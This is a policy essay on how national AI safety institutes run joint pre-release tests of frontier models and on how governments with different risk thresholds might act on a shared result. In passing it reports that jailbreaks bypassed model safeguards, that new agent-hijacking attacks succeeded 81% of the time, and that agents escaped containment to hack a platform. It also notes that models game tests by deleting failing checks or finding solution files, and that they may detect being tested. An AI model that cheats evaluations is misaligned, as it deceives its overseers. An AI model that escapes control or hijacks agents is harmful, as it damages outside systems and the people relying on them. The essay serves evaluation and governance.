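The UK and US institutes went further than the Network by testing models before release. They published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Each institute ran its own tests of both models' abilities in hacking, biology and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, and the US institute found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

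The hacking results for o1 show most clearly why having two testers is useful. The US institute used 40 public exercises, and o1 solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it had tested. The UK institute used a different set, mostly its own, and found o1 roughly level with the best earlier model. Someone who read only the American result would have seen a clear advance that the British tests did not find. The institutes described their findings as preliminary and did not say whether either model was fit for release.

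The US and UK institutes don't appear to have published another joint pre-deployment report since, but they have worked together in looser ways. In January 2025, the US institute reported that it and the UK institute's specialists had developed new methods of hijacking AI agents. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

OpenAI's 2025 account of its work with both institutes describes separate jobs. The US centre looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, while the UK institute tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI fixed the flaws the US centre reported, which was a practical benefit of government testing. But each institute could have done its part without the other.

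### What the tests changed

None of these tests set a threshold or produced a joint verdict, and there is no public evidence that any of them delayed or prevented a release. The pilot and the multilingual exercise could hardly have done so, since anyone could already download the models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to use the multilingual results to judge whether a model was suitable for release. The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, so the developers could have responded to the findings, but both models went on sale.

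The exercises changed how institutes test. After the pilot, members agreed on prompts in advance, and after the multilingual exercise they separated human and automated grading. The Network doesn't appear to have published a fourth exercise. It has since concentrated on documenting good practice, and NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first document from this work.

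The US has also moved from testing to guidance. Its institute helped lead the pilot and contributed analysis to the hacking part of the multilingual exercise. It is not listed as a participant in the agent exercise, the Network's most recent joint test, although the testers used a version of Cybench that the US centre had built. The US still cooperates on methods. According to NIST, the preliminary consensus from the members' December 2025 meeting reflects many of the centre's own efforts, including its draft guidance for automated tests.

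Countries with very different laws have shown that they can divide the work of a joint test, find each other's mistakes and publish the results. The conditions were easy, because the models were mostly public or anonymous and no decision depended on the outcome. Testing an unreleased model together would be harder, because its developer has money at stake and one partner might restrict the model based on the result. Only the UK and the US have published a joint test of an unreleased model, and at the time neither had an AI-specific law that would have let it block the release because of the result.

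## When two institutes' results can be compared

Suppose one institute reports that a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 30% of its attempts, and another reports 60%. The model may have changed between the tests, one institute may have given it more time, or the difference may be due to chance. To tell these explanations apart, the institutes need a detailed record of how each ran its test and an estimate of how much the scores could vary by chance.

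### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

A test is repeatable if one institute gets about the same result each time it runs the test on the same model with the same set-up. It is reproducible if another institute, with its own staff and computers, gets about the same result from the same protocol. Suppose one institute scores a model at 61%, 62% and 63% in three runs, and its partner scores it at 74%, 74% and 75%. The test is repeatable at each institute but not reproducible between them. More runs would probably show the same gap, so the partners need to look for a difference in their set-ups.

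*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) defines reproducibility more narrowly, as how easily someone can repeat an experiment with the same code, data and settings and get the same results. Rerunning a partner institute's code may meet this definition, but it also repeats any mistakes in the code. Writing new code for the same protocol is a harder but more informative check.

A test is valid if it measures what the evaluators claim it measures. A model that saw the questions during training could score 90% in every laboratory in the Network, and the score would still be a poor measure of how it handles new problems. A result has external validity if it also holds outside the test, for example on a real company network where staff watch for intruders. The EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity and reproducibility, as NAAIMES notes in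 its best practice document.

### What to fix and what to record

The partners first have to make sure they are testing the same model. They need to check more than the product name, because a developer may supply several versions under one name. The same version can also be less capable when run by some providers, because they store its weights less precisely to save money or limit how much text it can process. NAAIMES recommends trying a few questions first and investigating if the scores are far from those the developer published.

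Next, the partners decide whether to test with the safeguards on. With safeguards on, a low score may mean that the model can't do the task or that it refuses to. If only one institute has access to a version without filters, the partners can't treat their scores as two measurements of the same ability. They should also record any jailbreaks they use.

The tools a model can use may change what a test measures. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US centre considers internet access an especially important choice, since a model may look up the answers. Models can also cheat offline by deleting a check that their code fails or by finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment.

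The token budget limits how much text a model can read and write while it works on a task. The UK institute caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. Institutes need to take the same care with time limits, because a model on a slow server will get less done in ten hours.

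Elicitation effort is harder to equalise. Two teams can use the same prompt, but it may suit one model and not another. If each team looks for its own best prompt, the more skilful or patient team will probably get a higher score. The partners can at least agree on how many working days each team spends on elicitation and record which configurations they tried.

The two institutes also have to agree on the number of runs and on whether one success in several attempts counts as solving a task. Some variation will remain, because even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, answers can vary with how the provider batches requests.

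Two institutes with identical test records can reach opposite verdicts if they score them differently. In spring 2026, the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The model finished it in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. An institute that counted finished attacks would score this at 30%, while one that counted steps would score it at 69%. If both set their threshold at 50%, only the second would report that the model had crossed it.

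If another language model grades the answers, both institutes should use the same version of it with the same instructions, and compare its grades with human grades on a sample. A few human grades per answer may not be enough, since for many common metrics even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few to test reliably whether a difference is due to chance, according to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026). More graders per answer usually means fewer questions on the same budget, and Korn and Welty built a framework for choosing between the two.

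Institutes that test in the same language should use the same translation and have a second native speaker check it, because a translator can make a question easier or vaguer without noticing. If the institutes also run the same tasks in English, they can separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of the tasks.

### The Network's best practice document

The Network's July 2026 document covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers. NAAIMES wrote it as non-binding guidance, mainly for third-party evaluators, which test other people's models.

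After settling their objective, evaluators should define the ability they want to measure, including what the definition leaves out, and justify their choice of tasks. For example, an institute that defines the ability as taking over a small, undefended network from the inside would have no grounds for claims about attacks on banks. Evaluators who use a public test should also check whether models may have trained on it, and whether the best models all now score too highly for the test to distinguish between them.

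NAAIMES says evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria and with the same graders. How far they standardise generation (the prompts and settings that produce the outputs) depends on their purpose. To find out how a particular prompt works across models, they should hold it constant, but to find out what each model can do at its best, they may need a different prompt for each. This is sensible, but it makes joint results harder to compare, because a gap between two best-performance scores may reflect the teams' skill as well as the models' ability.

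The most specific advice is about elicitation. NAAIMES describes tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score.

Such a split can make the score much less precise. A test with 40 tasks, like the one the Network used for its hacking exercises, would leave only about 10 for the final score. If the model solved 5 of them, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. NAAIMES presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. In a joint test, the partners must also use the same split. Otherwise one institute could tune a prompt on tasks that its partner has reserved for scoring,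 and sharing that prompt could inflate the partner's result.

Evaluators should keep full logs of what the model and the judge did, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code. They should label each run as debugging, tuning or final, so that nobody mistakes a trial run for a result. NAAIMES also recommends reading the records of failed runs and reporting any sign that the model detected it was being tested. A partner can use these records to find the cause of a discrepancy without repeating the whole test.

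The document does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, assessments by human experts, uplift studies or the interpretation of results. Many of its practices would also help in testing agents, but it largely leaves out the tests that matter most to a government worried about hacking or biological weapons. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice and what evaluators with little money should do first. The AI Security Institute says the Network plans to work on agents next.

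### NIST's draft and the open questions

The Network based its document partly on a US draft, NIST AI 800-2. The US centre released the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Both texts begin with objectives and then cover how to run a test, and both list comparability, external validity and cost control as design principles. The Network document gives third-party evaluators more specific advice on elicitation. NIST's draft has a third part on analysing and reporting results, which covers statistical analysis, sharing test records and qualifying claims. The Network recommends reporting uncertainty but otherwise does not cover how to interpret results, perhaps because its members' laws and thresholds start to matter at that stage.

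One criticism of the US draft also applies to joint tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, when repeated runs are essential for learning how consistent a model is. The Princeton researchers had evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally.

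Whether two institutes get the same result on each task depends partly on how consistent the model is. If it always solves the same 70% of tasks, their results will match on every task. If it has a 70% chance of solving each task, two institutes that run each task once will get different results on about 42% of them (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though their totals will be similar. They might then waste weeks looking for a fault in their set-ups.

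In February 2026, the Network published its areas of consensus and five open questions, which the AI Security Institute lists. Members have since written papers on three of the questions, with France advising on limited resources, Canada on openness, and Singapore on testing whole AI systems. Singapore's paper recommends building realistic test environments and measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it.

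Another open question is how flexible report templates should be. There is a good case for joint tests using a rigid template for settings such as the token budget and model version, because a missing entry can make a comparison impossible. It is still unclear whether evaluators should use risk models, which are accounts of how the ability they measure could lead to harm. Institutes can compare scores without a risk model, but their governments may then not know how to act on them.

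### Three successes in ten, then six

The UK institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same simulated network, and the model finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Suppose a government treats a model as dangerous if it would finish this attack at least half the time in the long run. The UK institute has set no such threshold. The test results are not enough to conclude that the older version was below this threshold and the newer one is above it.

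Ten runs are too few for that. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. For an observed rate p in n runs, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives about 31% to 83%. Both ranges include 50%, so neither result shows which side of the threshold the model is on.

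The two results don't prove that the newer version is better at this attack either. If two equally able versions had nine successes across their 20 runs, the newer one would have at least six of them about 18% of the time. Other evidence does point to an improvement, since the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had finished that one before. But a government would still not know whether the newer version's success rate on the first attack was above 50%.

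More runs would narrow the range. The table assumes that the newer version keeps succeeding 60% of the time.

| Successes | Runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 31–83% |
| 24 | 40 | 45–74% |
| 60 | 100 | 50.2–69% |
| 240 | 400 | 55–65% |

It would take about 100 runs to put the whole range above 50%. For a model that succeeded 30% of the time, 30 runs would be enough to put the whole range below 50%, because 30% is further from the threshold. The cost varies by test. Astra's median run on the UK institute's hardest network cost $429, and at that price 100 runs would cost roughly $43,000. A government deciding about a major release could afford that, but a small institute may not be able to afford it for every model.

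#### What more runs cannot fix

A hundred runs on one network measure a model's success on that network. The model might know that network's software unusually well and do worse on the next one. According to the Princeton researchers, NIST's draft separates two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions. Repeated runs reduce only the effect of the first. NIST has also tried a statistical method on 22 models and three public tests, and the method often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

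Suppose a model always solves half of the tasks of a certain kind and never solves the other half. If an institute picks 40 of these tasks at random, the model will usually score between 35% and 65%, depending on which tasks were picked. Repeating the test on the same 40 tasks will give the same score every time, so the institute can only get a more precise estimate by adding tasks.

Repeating a test also doesn't remove systematic errors, which push every run in the same direction. The UK institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per run, and its performance was still improving at that limit, so the test probably understates what the model could do with more tokens. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do against a well-defended company. Nobody knows whether these errors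 cancel out. Even a thousand runs would only give a precise estimate of how often the model succeeds with that budget on that undefended network.

### Guard bands

Regulators have long checked products against limits using imperfect instruments. One solution is a guard band, a safety margin beside the threshold that allows for measurement error. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces the metrology guide JCGM 106, uses the example of industrial waste water that may contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. If the instrument is often wrong by a nanogram, a sample that reads 9.8 could easily be over the limit. An inspector might therefore accept only samples that read 8 or less. The 2 nanograms between that cutoff and the limit of 10 are the guard band.

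With a wider band, the inspector is less likely to accept bad water (the consumer's risk) but more likely to reject good water (the producer's risk). No measurement can determine the right balance, and OIML treats the choice of both limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of falling short.

Two institutes can therefore agree on a threshold and a result but reach different verdicts. Suppose both treat a model as dangerous if its true success rate is at least 50%, and a model succeeds in 42 of 100 runs in a joint test. Institute X uses no guard band, so it clears any model that scores below 50%, including this one. Institute Y uses a guard band of 10 points, so it clears only models that score below 40% and does not clear this one.

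| | Institute X | Institute Y |
|---|---|---|
| Guard band | None | 10 points |
| Clears a model that scores | Below 50% | Below 40% |
| Verdict on 42 successes in 100 | Cleared | Not cleared |
| Chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 50% | 46% | 2% |
| Chance of not clearing a model whose true rate is 40% | 3% | 54% |

Institute Y almost never clears a model that is exactly at the threshold, but it holds back more than half of the models whose true rate is a safe 40%. Institute X rarely holds back a model at 40%, but it clears nearly half of those at the threshold. Which rule is better depends on how bad each mistake would be.

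A government can also put the band on the other side. If its law let it restrict a model only after proving it was dangerous, it might wait for a score of 60%. A model that scored 55% would then stay on the market, while Institute X would treat it as dangerous.

More testing can shrink this kind of disagreement, unlike a disagreement about values. With 400 runs, Institute Y could narrow its band to about 5 points and still have only a 2% chance of clearing a model at the threshold. If the model again succeeded 42% of the time, both institutes would clear it.

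JCGM 106 does not fit AI tests perfectly. It applies to a single quantity, defined closely enough to have essentially one true value. The share of runs in which a particular model version finishes a particular attack with 100 million tokens comes much closer to this than "hacking ability" does. The guide also assumes that evaluators have corrected for all significant systematic errors they know of. In AI tests, they often know the direction of an error, such as the error from weak elicitation, but not its size. They can widen the band to allow for it, but the extra width is a judgement, and they should state it separately from the part that covers chance.

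Some results will remain too close to a threshold for a clear verdict. The laboratory network Eurachem has guidance on decision rules that allow a conditional or inconclusive result as well as acceptance or rejection, an option that suits AI tests well. Both Mythos Preview results would be inconclusive for a 50% threshold, and reporting them that way would be more honest than giving a firm verdict based on ten runs.

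### Fixing the decision rule first

A guard band offers little protection if an institute chooses it after seeing the score. With 42 successes in 100, officials who wanted to release the model could plausibly argue for a band of 5 points, and officials who wanted to stop it could plausibly argue for 10. According to JCGM 106, evaluators normally establish and state their decision rule before the measurement. NAAIMES similarly regards preregistration as best practice, which means documenting, reviewing and approving the planned experiments and a draft report before starting work on the model.

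A protocol for two institutes testing a model on a simulated network could work as follows.

1. The partners write down the exact quantity they will measure, including the model version, the state of its safeguards, its tools, its budget and what counts as success.
2. Each institute tunes its prompts for the same number of days on a different network, so that neither has practised on the one that counts.
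3. Both run an older, public model first. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, they find the cause before they touch the new model.
4. Each government records its threshold, its guard band and what it will do about an inconclusive result. The partners exchange these documents.
5. Each institute completes 50 runs. A person who doesn't know whether a run succeeded decides whether to exclude it because of a technical fault.
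6. The partners combine the runs if the two sets agree within the range they set in advance, and investigate if they don't. Each government then applies its own rule.

The fourth step should also say whether the partners may add runs. If they kept testing until the score fell on the side they wanted, chance would eventually produce such a score. They could instead allow one extension, from 100 runs to 200. For a threshold of 50%, they might clear the model if it succeeded at most 39 times in the first 100 runs, or at most 85 times in all 200. A model exactly at the threshold would then have a total probability below 4% of passing by luck at either check.

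Unexpected problems will sometimes justify a change of plan, for example if the model finds a new way to cheat. The partners should then publish, or at least exchange, the original rule, the change and the reason for it. They should also limit the verdict to the version of the model they tested. If the developer supplies a newer version before release, as happened with Mythos Preview, the partners need to run the test again.

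## Rules for acting on a shared result when thresholds differ

At the end of that protocol, each government applies its own decision rule. Governments could also agree beforehand to act together. They have five main options.

- **Separate decisions:** the partners measure the risk together, and each country decides for itself.
- **Common minimum:** every partner withholds a model whose risk exceeds an agreed limit, and any of them may be stricter.
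- **Strictest member:** if one country would withhold the model, they all do.
- **Majority:** the countries vote, and they all follow the result.
- **Graded bands:** the partners agree on several levels of risk and on a joint action for each.

### One estimate, three thresholds

In the earlier example, Country A withholds a model if the probability of a certain harm exceeds 1%, and Country B does so if it exceeds 0.1%. Country C has a threshold of 0.3%. After a joint test, all three accept a central estimate of 0.2% and a plausible range of 0.05% to 0.8%.

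Suppose their common minimum is a limit of 0.5%, and their graded bands have boundaries at the three national thresholds. Below 0.1%, they do nothing. Between 0.1% and 0.3%, they run joint tests for another 30 days before the developer may release the model widely. Between 0.3% and 1%, only vetted users get access, and ministers meet within two weeks. Above 1%, all three withhold the model.

| Rule | Using the central estimate (0.2%) | Using the upper end (0.8%) |
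|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | A and C allow release; B withholds | A allows release; C and B withhold |
| Common minimum of 0.5% | A and C allow release; B withholds | All withhold |
| Strictest member | All withhold | All withhold |
| Majority | All allow release | All withhold |
| Graded bands | 30 more days of joint tests | Vetted users only; ministers meet |

Only the strictest-member rule gives the same verdict in both columns. Under majority rule, the verdict depends on the choice of estimate, because Country C has the deciding vote and its threshold lies between the two estimates. Countries A and B would each vote the same way on either estimate, but they still have a reason to argue about which one to use, since it decides C's vote.

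A government that wants to compare expected harm with expected benefit should use the average rather than either of these figures. The average is higher than the central estimate here because the range extends much further above that estimate than below it. If analysts give a weight of 50% to the central estimate of 0.2% and 25% to each end of the range, the average is about 0.31%. This is just above Country C's threshold, so Country C would withhold the model, although the central estimate is well below the threshold.

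The partners should therefore choose the figure before the test, as they would a guard band. The choice would not matter if more testing brought the upper end below 0.3%, because Country C would then allow release on any of these figures.

### Separate decisions and harm that crosses borders

Letting each government decide separately how to act on a shared result preserves its sovereignty. A government answers to its own citizens for the risks it accepts, and it may know things about its hospitals or its criminals that a foreign partner doesn't. This rule is also the easiest to agree on, since no government has to change its threshold.

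Recent agreements follow this approach. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including those of the UK, Canada, France and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. But they left it to "competent national authorities" to establish or recognise safety standards, and they set no shared risk threshold. The UK and Canada, which had renewed their partnership in October, will also share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

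If each country decides separately, the most lenient one in practice decides for everyone, because a model released in one country can do harm in another. If Country A allows release, a criminal there can use the model to attack a hospital in Country B. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone in Country B can download them too. Suppose 60% of the risk to Country B comes from people using the model elsewhere. A ban in Country B would then lower the probability of harm only from 0.2% to 0.12%, which is still above B's threshold, and B would lose the model's benefits.

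*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when any one actor can take an action alone, the action happens too often, even if everyone wants what is best for the world. In the paper's model, each actor estimates the value of the action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

Suppose releasing a model would do one unit of net harm, and countries' errors in estimating that effect are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each country then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release is beneficial. If any country can release the model on its own, the chance that at least one will do so is about 50% with four countries and 82% with ten. This can happen even if no country is reckless. Similarly, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia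 in 1859, and it took only one optimistic landowner to do it.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that actors share their evidence and reasoning first. If they still disagree, an actor that would go ahead alone should consider why the others decided against it and demand a larger expected benefit than it otherwise would. In one version of the model, an actor in a group of four should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

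A joint test is a good way to share evidence, and it makes separate errors less likely because the countries start from the same measurements. But it can't resolve the disagreement between Countries A and B, which already share an estimate and differ only in their thresholds.

A better objection to Country A's decision is that people in other countries bear part of the risk. Suppose that Country A set its 1% threshold by counting only harm to its own population, that any harm abroad would equal the harm at home, and that only Country A would benefit. Counting everyone's harm would halve the threshold to 0.5%, and Country A would then withhold the model based on the upper estimate.

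Liability could give developers a reason to consider harm to people in other countries. The Paris signatories recognised that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", but their declaration doesn't create any liability. If Country A's developer had to compensate victims in Country B, it would have to weigh their losses against its profits, though no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

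### A common minimum and the lowest standard

A common minimum limits how lenient any partner can be. In the example, Country A would have to withhold the model because the upper estimate is 0.8%, even though its own threshold is 1%.

The minimum standard also reduces the pressure on governments to compete for developers by relaxing their rules. A developer can launch its model in the most lenient country first, or move its business there. Country C might respond by raising its threshold from 0.3% to 1%, and Country B might then feel it had to follow. With a minimum standard of 0.5%, neither could raise its threshold above that level, and Country C would be less likely to lose developers by keeping its threshold at 0.3%.

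Getting Country A to agree would be difficult, because it has no obvious reason to accept a limit below 1% unless the others offer something in return, such as access to their markets or test results. If they settle on 1%, the limit won't change any current verdict, because all three countries already withhold models above that level. It would still stop them from raising their thresholds above 1% later.

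Developers and governments can also come to treat a minimum standard as a maximum. A developer that meets the 0.5% limit may complain that Country B's stricter threshold is unfair, and Country A may support the complaint. The agreement should therefore state that members may set stricter thresholds.

Minimum precautions may be easier to negotiate than a minimum level of risk. The developers that signed the Paris Declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. The commitment also covers training and internal use, which a limit on public release would miss, and models can harm outsiders without being publicly released. For example, Reuters' *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research* reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked the AI platform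 Hugging Face.

Such precautions also need enforcement. Libnanews reported that the French presidency's communiqué on the declaration included no timetable for carrying it out and no system of sanctions.

### Vetoes

The strictest-member rule deals directly with cross-border harm, since no partner releases a model that another considers too dangerous. It also removes the incentive to look for a lenient country within the group. Even if Countries A and C abandoned their thresholds, the group would still follow Country B's.

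But this gives every country a veto, and a country that uses its veto doesn't bear all the losses that result. In the earlier example, Country A calculates that release at a risk of 0.2% would bring it a net gain of 8 units. Country B could block the release without bearing the loss of that gain, so it would have little reason to reconsider.

Vetoes create the opposite problem from separate decisions, because one country's mistake can block a beneficial release. Suppose release would do one unit of net good and countries make the same random errors as before. If any of ten countries can block it, there is an 82% chance that at least one will do so by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They presume that some vetoes reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest disagreement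 about the common good. Partners in a joint test would also have trouble telling the two apart.

History doesn't clearly favour caution either. Bostrom and his co-authors concede this, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the concession as part of its argument against them. Always letting the most worried party decide might have prevented some disasters, but it would also have prevented some valuable discoveries.

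The veto is easier to defend if the partners restrict it to decisions that nobody can reverse. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case. For a model on the developer's own servers, the partners could let a veto lapse after 90 days unless the objecting country presents new evidence. Even with these limits, a home country might refuse to accept a foreign veto. For example, such a veto would be hard to reconcile with the US centre's mandate to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

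### Majorities and medians

Under majority rule, no single country can block a release or force one on the others. Each country votes to withhold the model if the estimate exceeds its threshold, so the result follows the median threshold, which is Country C's 0.3%. Countries A and B gain nothing by exaggerating their positions, because the median would still be 0.3% even if B claimed a threshold of zero and A claimed one of 50%.

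The outvoted country loses its sovereignty over the decision, though. On the central estimate, Country B has to admit a model it considers too risky, and on the upper estimate, Country A has to withhold one it wants. Equal votes also give both countries the same say, even though most of the harm might fall on Country B or most of the benefit might go to Country A.

The group's decision can depend on who belongs to it. If two countries with thresholds of 1% and 2% joined, the median would rise from 0.3% to 1%, and the group would allow release even on the upper estimate. Members would therefore have a reason to admit countries that agree with them. A developer seeking a favourable vote would need to persuade only Country C, perhaps by promising to build a data centre there.

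If the Network adopted majority rule, a vote among its ten members could end in a tie. Other members might also object that France's view counted twice, because France and the EU are both members and France is already subject to the EU's AI Act.

### Graded bands

Graded bands allow responses between full release and no release. In the example, each band corresponds to the number of countries that would withhold the model on their own: zero below 0.1%, one between 0.1% and 0.3%, two between 0.3% and 1%, and three above 1%. The joint response becomes stronger as that number rises.

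Country A may find this easier to accept than a veto. In the earlier example, it lost a tenth of its benefit to a month's delay, but it would lose all of it to a permanent veto. Country B gets more evidence and a month to repair its hospital computers. A small error in the risk estimate also matters less, because it usually moves the model by no more than one band.

A range as wide as 0.05% to 0.8% is harder to handle because it covers three bands, and the partners still have to decide which figure to use. They could use the central estimate to decide who gets access and the upper end to decide how much discussion is necessary. The central estimate of 0.2% would then trigger the 30 days of tests, and the upper estimate of 0.8% would trigger a meeting of ministers.

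The partners also need to settle what happens on day 31 if they still disagree. Country A has a reason to stall if the developer may then release the model. If the developer may not, Country B has a reason to stall and could use requests for more tests as a veto. A default of limited access, with a further deadline, would give both countries a reason to negotiate.

A developer can limit access to a model only while it controls the model. Once it publishes the weights, any vetted user can pass them to anyone. The partners might therefore require a model to be in the lowest band, below 0.1%, before its developer publishes the weights.

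### When the home country ignores the verdict

Suppose Country A is the developer's home country and allows release regardless of what its partners conclude. Letting each country decide separately still works as intended, because Country A promised only to share results. Countries B and C can restrict sales at home and warn likely victims, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did after the tests of Astra.

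A common minimum is still partly useful because Countries C and B can make it a condition of access to their markets. If the developer expects to earn 30% of its revenue there, it will probably add safeguards that cost 5% of its revenue, but it might give up those markets if the safeguards cost 40%. Market access gives the two countries no such influence over a developer that publishes its weights for free.

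The advantage of the strictest-member and majority rules over separate decisions is that they bind the lenient country. In this case they don't, so they lose most of their value. A joint verdict may still embarrass Country A or help Countries B and C present a common position.

The other partners can still take some of the graded actions without Country A. Their ministers can meet, and their institutes can test the public version of the model. Limiting access to vetted users requires either the developer or its government to cooperate. When the partners write the bands, they should therefore include in each at least one action that doesn't depend on the home country, such as warning hospitals and power companies.

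Countries C and B also have to consider that Country A may stop giving them access to unreleased models if they use joint results to restrict its companies. They would then have to test models after release.

This case is realistic, because many leading developers are American and the US government did not sign the Paris Declaration. A company can promise to respect a joint verdict even if its government won't. But Google, Meta and xAI have not signed the declaration either, and companies are most likely to break a voluntary promise when keeping it would be expensive.

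### How a vote can contradict itself

Countries A, B and C voted only on whether the risk was too high. Voting is less reliable when the verdict depends on several questions. Suppose three institutes agree that a model is unsafe if it can carry out a serious cyberattack and its safeguards fail. They then reach the following judgements.

| | Is the model capable? | Do its safeguards fail? | Is it unsafe? |
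|---|---|---|---|
| Institute 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Institute 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Institute 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each institute's judgements are consistent, but the majority judgements contradict each other. The group has concluded that the model is capable, that its safeguards fail and that it is not unsafe, even though every institute agreed that a capable model with failing safeguards is unsafe.

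Legal scholars first drew attention to this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures for turning members' yes-or-no judgements into group judgements that work for every combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, and treat every question the same way. No such procedure can guarantee that the group will answer every question, avoid contradictions and accept whatever follows from its own answers.

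The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem with somewhat different conditions. Under this theorem, a procedure for questions connected like these can meet all the conditions only if one member decides everything. A group of governments is unlikely to accept that, so it has to give up one of the conditions.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified one pattern of views that avoids this problem. The members can be put in a single order, such as from most to least worried, so that on every question all those who answer yes are on one side of those who answer no. If Institute 3 had answered no to both questions, the three institutes would have fit this pattern. The majority would then have found the model capable, its safeguards adequate and the model not unsafe,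 which is what Institute 2, in the middle, believes. No single order works for the original vote, because Institute 2 is more worried about the model's abilities and Institute 3 about its safeguards.

The group could also demand more than a simple majority. List and Pettit report that with three questions, requiring more than two-thirds rules out contradictions. Fewer than a third of the members would then disagree with each group judgement, so at least one member would agree with all three. If each member's judgements are consistent, the group's must be too. In the Network, the threshold would be seven votes out of ten. But the three institutes in the table would need unanimity, which they don't have on any question, so they would reach no verdict and would need a default, such as further tests.

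Replacing yes-or-no votes with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose each institute gives a probability of 90% where it answered yes and 10% where it answered no, and treats the two questions as independent. The average probability is 63% that the model is capable and 63% that its safeguards fail. Multiplying these averages gives a 40% probability that the model is unsafe. If each institute multiplies its own figures first, the three results are 81%, 9% and 9%, with an average of 33%. A group that treats anything above 35% as unsafe would judge the model unsafe by the first method and safe by the second.

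### Voting on premises or on conclusions

The most practical solution is to treat some questions differently from others. The partners can vote on the premises (whether the model is capable and whether its safeguards fail) and deduce the verdict from the results, in which case they would call the model in the example unsafe. Or they can vote only on the conclusion, in which case they would not call it unsafe.

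The institutes should choose the voting method before they know each other's judgements. Otherwise, those that want to restrict the model will argue for a vote on the premises, and those that want to release it will argue for a vote on the conclusion.

Voting on premises is the more cautious method here. Any majority that considers the model unsafe must also affirm both premises, so this method flags every model that a vote on the conclusion would flag, and some others. To see how much difference this makes, suppose each of the three institutes answers each question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent.

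| The truth about the model | Chance that a vote on the premises finds it unsafe | Chance that a vote on the conclusion finds it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, and its safeguards fail | 80% | 70% |
| Capable, but its safeguards hold | 9% | 7% |
| Not capable, and its safeguards hold | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the premises catches about 10 percentage points more of the unsafe models and raises a few more false alarms. But if every model is capable and fewer than about one in five has safeguards that fail, voting on the conclusion is right slightly more often, because the extra false alarms outnumber the extra catches. A government that fears a missed danger much more than a false alarm might still prefer to vote on the premises.

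Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, reached a similar conclusion for groups. Voting on the premises is always better if the group wants to be right for the right reasons. If it only wants the right verdict, voting on the premises is still better in most cases, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. The reasons matter in a joint test because the developer can't tell from a verdict of "unsafe" alone whether to strengthen the model's refusals or remove an ability from it.

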